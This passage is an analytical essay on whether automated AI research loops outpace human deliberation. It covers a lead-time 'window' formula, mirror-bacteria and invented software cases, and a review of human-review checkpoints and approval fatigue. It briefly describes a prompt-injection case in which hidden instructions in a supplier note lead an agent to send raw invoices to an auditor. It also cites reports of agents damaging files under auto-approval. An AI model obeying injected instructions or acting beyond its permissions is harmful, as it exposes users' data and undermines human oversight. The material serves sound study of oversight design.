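Karpathy's loop took about four minutes per experiment, but most published times are for whole projects, which contain many passes through a loop. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, October 2026) describes a run in which Google's model worked unattended for 11 hours to speed up a software toolkit. The model had to find slow spots that involved several of the toolkit's nearly 800 files. The run cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40%. In the morning, human reviewers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four.

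Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade in its own operations started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days of work. In another case, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so in practice nobody would have done it.

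The psychology system took an average of 17 hours of processing to go from hypothesis to manuscript, and each study cost about $114 to process. Paying the 288 volunteers cost about another $4,500. Only the first study collected new data, and the other two reanalysed it with different hypotheses. Once the data existed, the system could produce another study in less than a day without new volunteers.

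### Evidence that research as a whole has not sped up much

A loop can get much faster without research as a whole doing the same. Anthropic itself refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that writing and running code takes 60% of a project and becomes 52 times faster. The project then becomes about 2.4 times faster, and even instant coding would bring that only to 2.5, because the other 40% takes as long as before. At Anthropic, human code review is part of what remains.

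Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up of the whole research process and did not find a significant one. It surveyed 12 of its senior leaders and specialists, measured how much of its code AI agents were writing, and tracked its models' progress on an index that combines 92 tests. It published the results in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main findings.

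AI had written more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. But people handed only 11.9% of code changes over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5% in April. The rest still needed a person to work on them, and a person checked every change before release. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

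The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the acceleration may not be real. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

Six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that Google's recent progress had sped up because of advances in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their successors. He gave no figure for the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

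Both statements may be right. Google had released another model, Neon, in the meantime, and an effect too small to stand out in October could have grown by late November. Still, the October report deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes newer measurements, because it is based on a survey and a count, while the November remark is an executive's explanation of his company's success.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with the October report because they mostly describe single tasks with a fixed goal. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a correct estimate would only measure people's output, and a company whose staff produce four times as much doesn't necessarily reach its next important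 result in a quarter of the time. Premise 2 of the argument from speed therefore has good support for the cycle time of individual loops but much weaker support for lead time.

### What stays slow

Outside computing, the experiment itself often takes most of the time. Human cells in a dish usually need about a day to divide, so an experiment that depends on ten rounds of division lasts about ten days, whether a person or a machine runs it. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. According to Anthropic, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, although it might help people run more productive trials.

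Robotic laboratories remove the human part of the delay. A robot can pipette all night and start the next experiment as soon as the last one ends. The idea is older than today's AI models. Luo and colleagues mention a "Robot Scientist" that, by 2009, could form and test hypotheses about the genes behind yeast metabolism. Many newer systems still leave the bench work to people. Robin, for example, looks for possible drugs by generating hypotheses. Human researchers test these in a laboratory, and the system then refines its ideas.

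Robots can also run many experiments side by side, which produces more results without shortening the cycle. If a laboratory replaces one ten-day cell experiment with a hundred at once, it gets an average of ten results a day instead of one every ten days, but each round still takes ten days. Someone who sees a worrying result on the first day of a new round has nine days to stop the next round, the same as without the robots, but they have a hundred results to look through instead of one.

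AI shortens the work around an experiment more easily than the experiment itself. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) advertises tools that carry out complex genetic and structural analyses in minutes rather than hours. When growing cells takes ten days, saving a few hours on analysis makes little difference. The psychology system got around its physical limit by recruiting volunteers online, but it still had to wait for them to complete the tasks.

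The supply of chips and electricity also limits AI research. Anthropic thinks that chip production or the expansion of power grids could hold back progress more than any lack of intelligence. Money can ease the shortage up to a point. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. But chip supply mostly limits the number and size of experiments a laboratory can run, and a small experiment on chips it already owns can still finish in minutes.

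Physical limits therefore leave far more time for deliberation in some fields than in others. Biologists who had to decide about a hazardous experiment would probably still have days or weeks while cells grew, but researchers whose experiments run entirely on computers would not have that delay. Even in biology, the delay gives less protection when the irreversible step is publishing a method, because researchers can post a protocol online without waiting for cells to grow.

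### The decisions that remain with people

In all of these projects, people chose the problem and decided what would count as success, either by writing the scoring rule or by picking an existing test. Anthropic regards this kind of judgement, along with knowing which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, as the main advantage people still have.

People also decided which results left the laboratory. Google's reviewers rejected most of the overnight optimisations. Yamada and colleagues sorted through The AI Scientist's output at each stage before sending three papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with permission from the organisers and a university ethics board. One paper scored well enough that the organisers would probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do regardless of the reviews, because scientists had not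 yet agreed on standards for publishing fully automated research. This small pause for deliberation worked because they had made the decision before they knew whether any paper would succeed.

None of these decisions has to stay with people. Kavukcuoglu says that Google will keep human oversight for fear of losing control, but a competitor could choose otherwise. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. Its test of next steps gives this some support, though the test covers small choices within a project and not the choice of project.

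Even if people keep choosing the problems, each choice now leads to much more work. A researcher doing experiments by hand effectively decided each day whether to continue. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments after he started it, and Wen and colleagues' agents worked for 800 hours on one question. People may also have less time for each choice, since Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

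People then have to weigh more of their doubts at the start, when they know least about where the work will lead. That can be enough, as it was when Pollack objected to Mertz's plan. But the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, even though the researchers knew their problem well. If the problem had been hazardous, the researchers would have misjudged which parts needed more thought.

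## How to measure whether there is time to reconsider

An obvious way to compare a research loop with a committee is to count the experiments the loop can finish while the committee makes up its mind:

*N* = *p* × *D* / *c*

Here *p* is the number of parallel runs, *D* is the deliberation time and *c* is the cycle time. The Berg letter and the Asilomar conference were seven months, or 213 days, apart. In that time, a laboratory whose experiments last three weeks could do about 10 in sequence. A loop with two-hour cycles could do about 2,550, and a company running 100 such loops in parallel could do 255,000. At the pace of Karpathy's agent, a single loop could do about 75,000.

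### Why counting cycles misleads

Deliberation may be more feasible than it looks from these numbers, because most of the cycles may achieve very little. A biologist who can do only ten experiments in seven months has to choose them carefully, while a loop can try ideas that a person would reject. Running loops in parallel also adds less than the total suggests, because an experiment can't build on one that is still running. The 255,000 cycles therefore form chains of at most 2,550 steps.

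More importantly, the cycles may all be reversible. If the company keeps its results private, it can stop after the 255,000th cycle and delete everything. People can therefore still be fully able to change their minds even when *N* is very large.

The count can also make a situation look safer than it is. If Mertz had put her SV40 recombinants into bacteria in 1972, a single experiment would have been enough to create the hazard that worried Pollack. A loop that automatically posts its results online can likewise cause harm in a single cycle.

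*N* is still useful for estimating how far the work will have advanced by the time people decide, if nobody stops it. If a committee starts from a report on the first 100 cycles and deliberates for seven months, the report will be about 2,550 cycles out of date when the committee decides. That is a good reason to halt the loop during the deliberation, but it doesn't show that the deliberation came too late.

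### The window formula

A better measure starts from the irreversible step and works backwards:

*W* = *L* − *n* − *e*

The lead time, *L*, runs from the first visible warning to the irreversible step. The time to notice, *n*, runs from that warning until somebody who can act on it recognises it. The time to take effect, *e*, runs from the decision to stop until the work has stopped. The window for hesitation is the time that remains, *W* = *L* − *n* − *e*. A pause is possible if *W* ≥ *D*, where *D* is the time people need to deliberate.

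In the earlier example, the lead time was 30 days and people took 10 days to notice, which left a window of 20 days if they could stop the release instantly. If they need three days to stop it, the window is 17 days.

Cycle time does not appear in this formula, so faster cycles matter only if they bring the irreversible step closer or produce so many other results that people take longer to notice the warning.

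Two of the terms are fairly easy to measure. A loop's logs record when each result appeared, so a company that also recorded when a person first opened it would know the shortest time anyone could have taken to notice. A drill would show how long a stop takes. *L* is much harder to measure, because people know it for certain only after the irreversible step has happened. Until then they have a range of estimates, and planning around the short end is safer because deliberating too early usually does less harm than deliberating too late.

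*D* depends on what people have to settle before the irreversible step. If everyone who could take that step will respect an agreement to stop, as in 1974, *D* is just the time it takes to reach it. If some of them won't, the whole deliberation has to fit into the window.

*D* also depends on what is at stake. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *The Socratic PAUSE*, an essay about checking AI's contributions to research, that researchers should pause for a more thorough check when more depends on the decision, when they know the field less well, or when a mistake would be harder to undo. On that view, *D* should be longest for irreversible steps in unfamiliar fields.

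### A lead time of years: mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one. Proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all these molecules in the opposite form.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror-image bacterium, and it might spread if it escaped from a laboratory. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists Esvelt and Church, the gene-drive researchers, among the authors. According to Chemistry World, the group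 recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would not be dangerous, but wanted research into the risks to continue.

The scientists thought the capability was "at least a decade away", as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026) reports. Other accounts give a range of 10 to 30 years, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* adds a cost of about half a billion dollars. At the short end of the range, *L* was ten years in December 2024. The time to notice was close to zero, at least for biologists, because the warning came from the scientists' own analysis and they published it. Nobody knows how long a worldwide stop would take to come into force. If it took two years, the window would be

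*W* = 10 − 0 − 2 = 8 years,

which is more than thirteen times the seven months between the Berg letter and Asilomar.

Two of the ten years have passed. Participants at a 2025 conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, reports both and quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

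The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested negotiating an international code of conduct, along with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, in the medium term. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, the think tank RAND proposed a strategy in July 2026 to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore that September.

It is less clear whether the danger has come closer. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built enzymes that can copy mirror-image genetic material. The Straits Times' article adds that AI is speeding up progress and that the window may not stay open for long. Yet kz24.news reported in October that the World Health Organization still considered mirror life at least about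 a decade away. That estimate is too rough to show that the window has not shrunk, although taken literally it would move the earliest date from 2034 to 2036.

A bigger uncertainty is which step to count as irreversible. Releasing a living mirror bacterium would clearly qualify, but an earlier step might too. The UN board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people could attempt it. Once enough of the methods are public, a stop would have to reach all those people, and *e* would grow even before anyone had made a mirror bacterium. Scientists don't want to stop all the earlier work, because mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. So people have to decide where to draw the line well before the final step, and the useful window is probably shorter than eight years.

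### A lead time of days: an invented software case

Suppose a company runs a loop that looks for cheaper ways to retrain AI models, and a script publishes the loop's best methods on a public website every Friday at 9 a.m. On Monday at 9 a.m. the loop finds a method that also removes a model's safety training, so that the model no longer refuses to help with weapons. The result goes into a log. The research team reads the log on Wednesday at 9 a.m., and it takes six hours to switch off the script because another team runs the website. In hours,

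*W* = 96 − 48 − 6 = 42.

To decide whether to publish, the company wants to hear from security specialists and from outside researchers who could use the method to build defences. Consulting both groups takes five days, or 120 hours, so the window is too short.

An instant alert on Monday morning would widen the window to 90 hours, which is still not enough. Holding every method back for an extra week before publication would help more, widening the window to 210 hours even if the team kept reading its logs on Wednesdays.

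The company could also do what the scientists did in 1974 and pause the work before discussing it. If the research team agrees within an hour to switch off the script, 42 hours is plenty, and the five days of discussion can happen afterwards. This works as long as no other company is about to publish the same method.

The company's window to reconsider is shorter than its five-day deliberation, and one scheduled publication is enough to close it. Counting cycles would have made this case look far less urgent than a pause on the scale of Asilomar. With two-hour cycles, a single loop completes only 60 more experiments during a five-day deliberation, compared with 2,550 during a seven-month one.

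### How slow steps keep the window open

The steps that remain slow limit how much automation can shorten lead times. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

When AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, *f* is 0.8 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Ten months of work then take 2.8 months. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 5, because people would still need two months for the remaining 20%. At that limit, a lead time of 35 months would fall to seven months.

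This assumes that the slow steps are spread evenly through the work, which they often aren't. Suppose that in the ten-month project, people do all two months of their work at the start, choosing the problem and designing the experiments, and the first warning appears when the automated work begins. The lead time is then 0.8 months, or about 24 days. If people instead do their two months of work at the end, reviewing the results before release, the lead time is 2.8 months, three and a half times as long, even though the project takes the same total time.

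For mirror-image bacteria, laboratory work would probably keep *f* fairly low. If AI made half of the remaining work ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8, and the eight years left at the short end of the estimate would become 4.4. Subtracting two years for a stop to take effect leaves a margin of 2.4 years, which is much smaller than before but still several times longer than the Asilomar moratorium.

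Human code review at Anthropic is an example of a slow step near the end of the work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They are a better measure of the burden on reviewers, who have to read the code whether or not it is worth much. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care.

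The resulting review queue gives people some time, and a reviewer might ask what a piece of code is for. But reviewers mostly look for bugs. They can approve bug-free code for a project that ought to stop, so the delay helps only if somebody uses it to think about the project as a whole.

Companies also have good reason to get rid of the queue. Anthropic writes that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation has. At Anthropic, Claude already checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai and found that this check would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. As the automated reviewer improves, it will become easier to argue that routine changes don't also need a human reader.

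The effect on the window could be large. If a company automated half of the 20% that people still did in the example above, *f* would rise to 0.9. The speed-up would go from 3.6 to 5.3, and its upper limit from 5 to 10. The time for reconsidering would shrink as a side effect of making reviews more efficient, without anyone choosing to shorten it. Much the same would happen if reviewers kept their role but read less carefully. An accidental bottleneck therefore protects people only until somebody fixes it. To keep that protection, the company has to decide that it is worth the delay.

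### Whether software is easier to stop

One objection is that people can halt software in seconds, so stopping should be easier now than it was in 1974. This is true for a single company running a loop on its own computers. The company can also save the loop's state and resume later, whereas a biologist who stops halfway may lose the cells. Because the company loses little by stopping, a stop should be easier to agree to.

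But stopping was physically easy in 1974 too. Mertz only had to leave her recombinants out of the bacteria. Noticing the hazard and getting people to agree took much longer, and a faster off switch does not help with either. In the invented case, even an instant stop would widen the window only from 42 hours to 48, and the company needs 120.

Stopping a whole field takes longer than stopping one loop. Anthropic thinks one laboratory could pause immediately but would achieve much less alone. A meaningful pause in advanced AI development would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that verification systems for other technologies took decades to build. If a pause can't take effect without verification, *e* may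 be the largest term in the formula. Stopping also can't recall a method or model that other people have already copied.

### Whether AI can speed up deliberation

AI might also shorten *D* by helping people understand what they are deciding about. A recent mathematical proof gives some idea of how much it can help.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The original hypothesis, from 1859, describes how prime numbers become rarer along the number line, and the generalized version extends it to a family of related functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of an argument. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that independent researchers reported compiling it within hours but thought it might take years to understand.

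The checking was finished by the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then, and several independent programs had accepted the proof of the original hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Alpöge himself could not yet fully explain the proof. He said he was not an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

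AI also sped up the writing of explanations. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with the help of three AI systems. The longer version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Other people produced explanations of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, largely with AI, but at the start of December nobody had independently reviewed them in full, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that left one key estimate unproved.

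That is a lot of progress in twelve days, and "years" may be too pessimistic. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will spend the next few months studying the proof for insights. Even if they understood it in that time, understanding it would have taken dozens of times longer than checking it. In Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari looks forward to learning more as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it". They have to do that partly by talking to one another, which is also how people deliberate.

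Deciding whether to continue a line of research is more like understanding the proof than checking it. Lean could check the proof because experts had already agreed on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has defined exactly when a hazardous experiment is safe enough, so a program has nothing comparable to check. The disagreement may also be partly about values, which more computation would not settle.

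AI could still help by summarising the evidence, finding relevant experts and raising objections that nobody had thought of, but Amdahl's law applies here as well. Suppose a seven-month deliberation consists of three months spent understanding the technical question and four months spent on meetings, objections and reaching agreement. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the whole deliberation takes 4.3 months, a speed-up of about 1.6. Research that is 80% automated goes 3.6 times faster, so a lead time of 14 months shrinks to 3.9. People who had twice as long as they needed before automation would then have slightly too little time, even though AI had sped up their deliberation too.

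People who use AI may also feel they understand a question sooner than they do. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that a fluent argument from an AI model can strengthen a researcher's belief without adding any evidence, and that agreement between AI models is not independent verification. They cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey does not show which caused which. Still, a committee that used AI to finish early would need a way to tell whether its members had understood the question or just stopped asking about it.

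The third premise of the argument from speed holds that deliberation does not get shorter, which is too strong if AI can shorten it at all. The argument only needs research to speed up by a larger factor than deliberation, with a difference large enough to close the window. That is likely for research that happens entirely on computers, where AI can take over most of the work. Under the assumed figures for mirror-image bacteria, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8 and deliberation by a factor of 1.6, so deliberation would almost keep pace.

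## Checkpoints that stop the loop for human review

A checkpoint before an irreversible step gives people as long as they need, because the step can't run until they decide. In the window formula, the lead time grows by however long they take. The invented company whose script published a dangerous method on a Friday would have had no deadline if the script had needed a person's approval first. A company that controls its own loop can therefore make time for review fairly easily, but getting someone to use that time is harder, and there is a lot of evidence that people approve things they have barely read.

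### What makes a loop pause

The simplest design puts checkpoints at fixed stages. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a research project into 23 stages, from choosing a topic to checking the citations, and can pause at any of them. A pause can also depend on how unsure the system is. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents Deep Research, which works in cycles and decides after each one whether to continue or ask the researcher. Other pauses depend on what the next step would do. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for maps and location data that has some fixed checkpoints but also stops before certain risky or costly steps.

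| | Fixed gates (AutoResearchClaw) | Uncertainty (Deep Research) | Consequences (NORA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the pause | The end of a chosen stage, such as experiment design | Contradictory findings, an ambiguous request or a choice between incompatible directions, among others | A need for login details, a very large download or a plan to use synthetic data |
| What the reviewer sees | The output of that stage | The current hypothesis and the proposed next tasks | The specific request |
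| Which decisions are open | Approve, or override with instructions | Approve, change the tasks, add data or change the objective | Allow, refuse or suggest another way |
| What happens if nobody answers | The project waits at the gate | The next cycle does not start | The agent does not take the step, and it can resume later from a saved position |

In all of these designs, the loop stays paused if nobody responds. A gate that opened by itself after an hour would not be a checkpoint, since work could pass it without anyone deciding. But a fast loop can lose a lot of work while it waits. If Karpathy's agent had reached a gate at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody had looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, it would have lost about 945 experiments. Such delays give users a strong incentive to switch the gates off, and both AutoResearchClaw and Deep Research have a mode that does so. Deep Research's autonomous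 mode runs for up to 20 cycles by default without stopping for human review.

Fixed gates are predictable, so a company can have the right expert available. But they come at the same points whatever the project is about. When AutoResearchClaw runs with three gates, ten stages separate the approval of the experiment plan from the final review. During those stages, the system writes the code, runs the experiment, analyses the results and drafts the paper. If a hazard first appeared in the results, no person would see it until the paper had been drafted.

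Pausing a loop when its results are uncertain can miss dangerous research, because dangerous results can be clear. Deep Research continues when it has a clear path and each cycle adds enough new information. If a loop found a reliable way to make a virus more transmissible, and every experiment supported it, there would be no contradiction to report. The loop would eventually pause because its hypothesis was stable and well supported, but only after the discovery was complete.

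Pauses triggered by an action's potential consequences are best suited to irreversible steps. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version that sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The system blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person.

An action's consequences can be hard to recognise. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. A research loop could similarly publish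 ten minor results that together amount to a dangerous method.

Software can catch some of these cases by tracing which data each file came from. One such monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in Hossain and colleagues' tests. When they let it block actions, the share of runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor blocked actions with incomplete histories as well as clear violations, which is the safer default when a step is irreversible.

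No trigger works for a problem the system fails to notice. In a study of flood risk in a New Jersey town, NORA relied on a map that left out many buildings, and the gap affected every later statistic. None of NORA's nine checkpoints covered this, because the agent assumed the map was complete.

### The AutoResearchClaw experiment

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how much human involvement helps. They gave AutoResearchClaw ten machine-learning topics and ran each under seven levels of intervention. Each run had to turn an idea into a finished paper, which received a quality score from 1 to 10. A score of 5 or more counted as acceptance.

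| Mode | Where the system received human input | Valid papers (of 10) | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate among valid papers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 2 | 25% | 4.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final review | 6 | 3 | 50% | 5.08 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design, final review | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5.03 |
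| CoPilot | All six stages covered by Pre- and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 7.27 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 42.9% | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5.19 |

Targeted help at six stages did much better than approval at every stage. For example, one topic was a comparison of ways to test statistical models on small data sets. In the run without human input, all eight methods produced identical results. An automatic check flagged this, but nothing made the system wait for someone to read the warning, so it wrote the paper anyway. The paper also passed the check for made-up numbers because its numbers were real measurements, even though they were useless. In the CoPilot run, the human guidance had asked the system to confirm that the methods gave different results. The CoPilot paper scored 8, compared with 4 for the paper written without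 human input.

Early and late human input fixed different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an unmanageable experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with what the system had measured, but it couldn't supply missing measurements. Of the 13 runs that produced no valid paper, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without a usable result.

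The experiment is small, and the acceptance rates exaggerate the gap because they leave out runs that produced no valid paper. Out of all ten topics, CoPilot had seven accepted papers and Gate-Only had five. Luck also matters a great deal. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the system three times per topic without human input and kept the best result. The mean score was 5.62, higher than the single-run scores for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step, so rerunning the system may help about as much as some forms of review.

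The number of interventions is also unclear. The results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot needed fewer in both sets of figures, but the difference is much smaller in the text.

More importantly for real checkpoints, no person reviewed the work. Liu and colleagues used scripted interventions, and most of those in Step-by-Step simply approved the stage. The result suggests that approvals without guidance add little beyond three well-placed gates. It can't show how fatigue or boredom would affect a person who has to give 23 approvals.

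The score measures how good a paper is, not whether anyone should have done the project. A clear and careful paper on making a virus more transmissible could score 8. In this experiment, human input made projects more likely to succeed, and it would do the same for a hazardous project.

### Approval fatigue and pauses that learn

AutoResearchClaw also has a feature called SmartPause, which estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and pauses the run when the estimate passes a threshold. SmartPause adjusts the threshold using the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher tends to override it and continues without review where the researcher nearly always approves.

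This saves time if approval means that the researcher checked the work and agreed with it, but often approval doesn't mean that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

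Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

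Anthropic published these figures to promote that automated check, and people might be more careful with their own projects than the testers were in a practice environment, where they had little of their own to lose. But other studies have found similar results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Fewer than half of those who answered questions about permission requests said they read the requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One participant complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds".

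Inattention also causes harm outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the users had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

A system that learns when to pause from a reviewer's approvals can't distinguish a reviewer who agrees from one who has stopped reading. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues recommend against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. With SmartPause, a tired researcher would probably get fewer pauses at the stages they had stopped checking. Once the system proceeds without pausing at a stage, the researcher has fewer chances to override it there, so little would bring the pauses back.

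Even a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve nearly every plan if hazards are rare. Suppose one experiment plan in 500 is dangerous and the reviewer catches every one. The reviewer still approves 99.8% of the plans. If the checkpoint were removed because of that high approval rate, the next dangerous plan would go through. A checkpoint that seldom changes anything may still be needed to stop the rare dangerous plan.

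Companies could exempt the checkpoints before irreversible steps from this kind of learning. They could also occasionally plant an obviously hazardous plan, as Anthropic's experimenters did, to see whether the reviewer catches it. Catching it would be evidence that the reviewer's other approvals are based on careful review.

Asking reviewers about larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. People may have stronger opinions about plans than about commands, but a plan also gives them enough context to disagree.

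Anthropic drew a different conclusion and made the automated check the default for most users. An automated check is reasonable for dangerous commands such as deleting a database, because engineers can describe them in advance. It also makes long unattended runs easier. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses this mode for research agents that work overnight to improve a score and hand over finished code in the morning. The check can stop such an agent from leaking data, but it has no similar description of which projects people should reconsider.

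### The Socratic Pause

Celik and Al-Hashimi proposed a more demanding checkpoint in November 2026. In their "Socratic Pause", a researcher treats any AI contribution as provisional until they have questioned it. They recommend pausing at four decision gates: when researchers pick a hypothesis to pursue, first test a method, start to treat a result as a claim, and write up that claim for others. They also recommend pausing whenever several conclusions rest on an unchecked assumption or the work has moved outside the researchers' expertise.

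The pause has five steps, whose initials spell PAUSE. Celik and Al-Hashimi illustrate them with an invented team whose AI system has designed a robot controller. In simulation, the robot follows its path more accurately, and the team wants to move to real hardware.

- Pin down the claim: the team specifies the conditions under which the controller should work and adds a safety requirement, which a lower average error doesn't satisfy.
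- Ask and challenge: they consider what a specialist would object to, which leads them to look at how they ran the simulation and what they compared the controller with.
- Uncover assumptions and alternatives: they find that nobody has compared the simulated sensor noise with real sensors. Nobody tuned the old controller as carefully as the new one either, so the comparison may be unfair.
- Scrutinise the evidence: they check the noise against real measurements, rerun the simulation and schedule hardware tests.
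- Exercise judgement: they choose one of four outcomes and record the reason.

The outcomes are to accept the contribution for a stated use, revise it and examine it again, reject it, or defer the decision. The invented team defers because it still has to make a fair comparison with the old controller. Having the option to defer is better than having only "approve" or "deny", because an unsure reviewer can say what is missing without having to prove the idea wrong. Recording rejections also matters, because an automated loop might otherwise propose the same idea again the next day.

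The pause is meant to limit verification debt. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that delay alone doesn't create this debt. An unchecked idea can sit in a notebook for months without harm as long as nobody builds on it, but an automated loop may build on it in the next cycle.

Celik and Al-Hashimi would keep a gate closed until people have checked the claims that the next stage depends on, or until an accountable person explicitly agrees to go ahead with some of them unchecked. If the reviewer lacks the expertise, the gate would stay closed until someone qualified has reviewed the claims. A manager in a hurry could still let many unchecked claims through, but there would be a record of who accepted them. To find what needs checking, Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest a map that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests. If an assumption turns out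 to be wrong, people can follow the links to everything that relied on it. AI could help draw the map, but people would decide what counts as checked.

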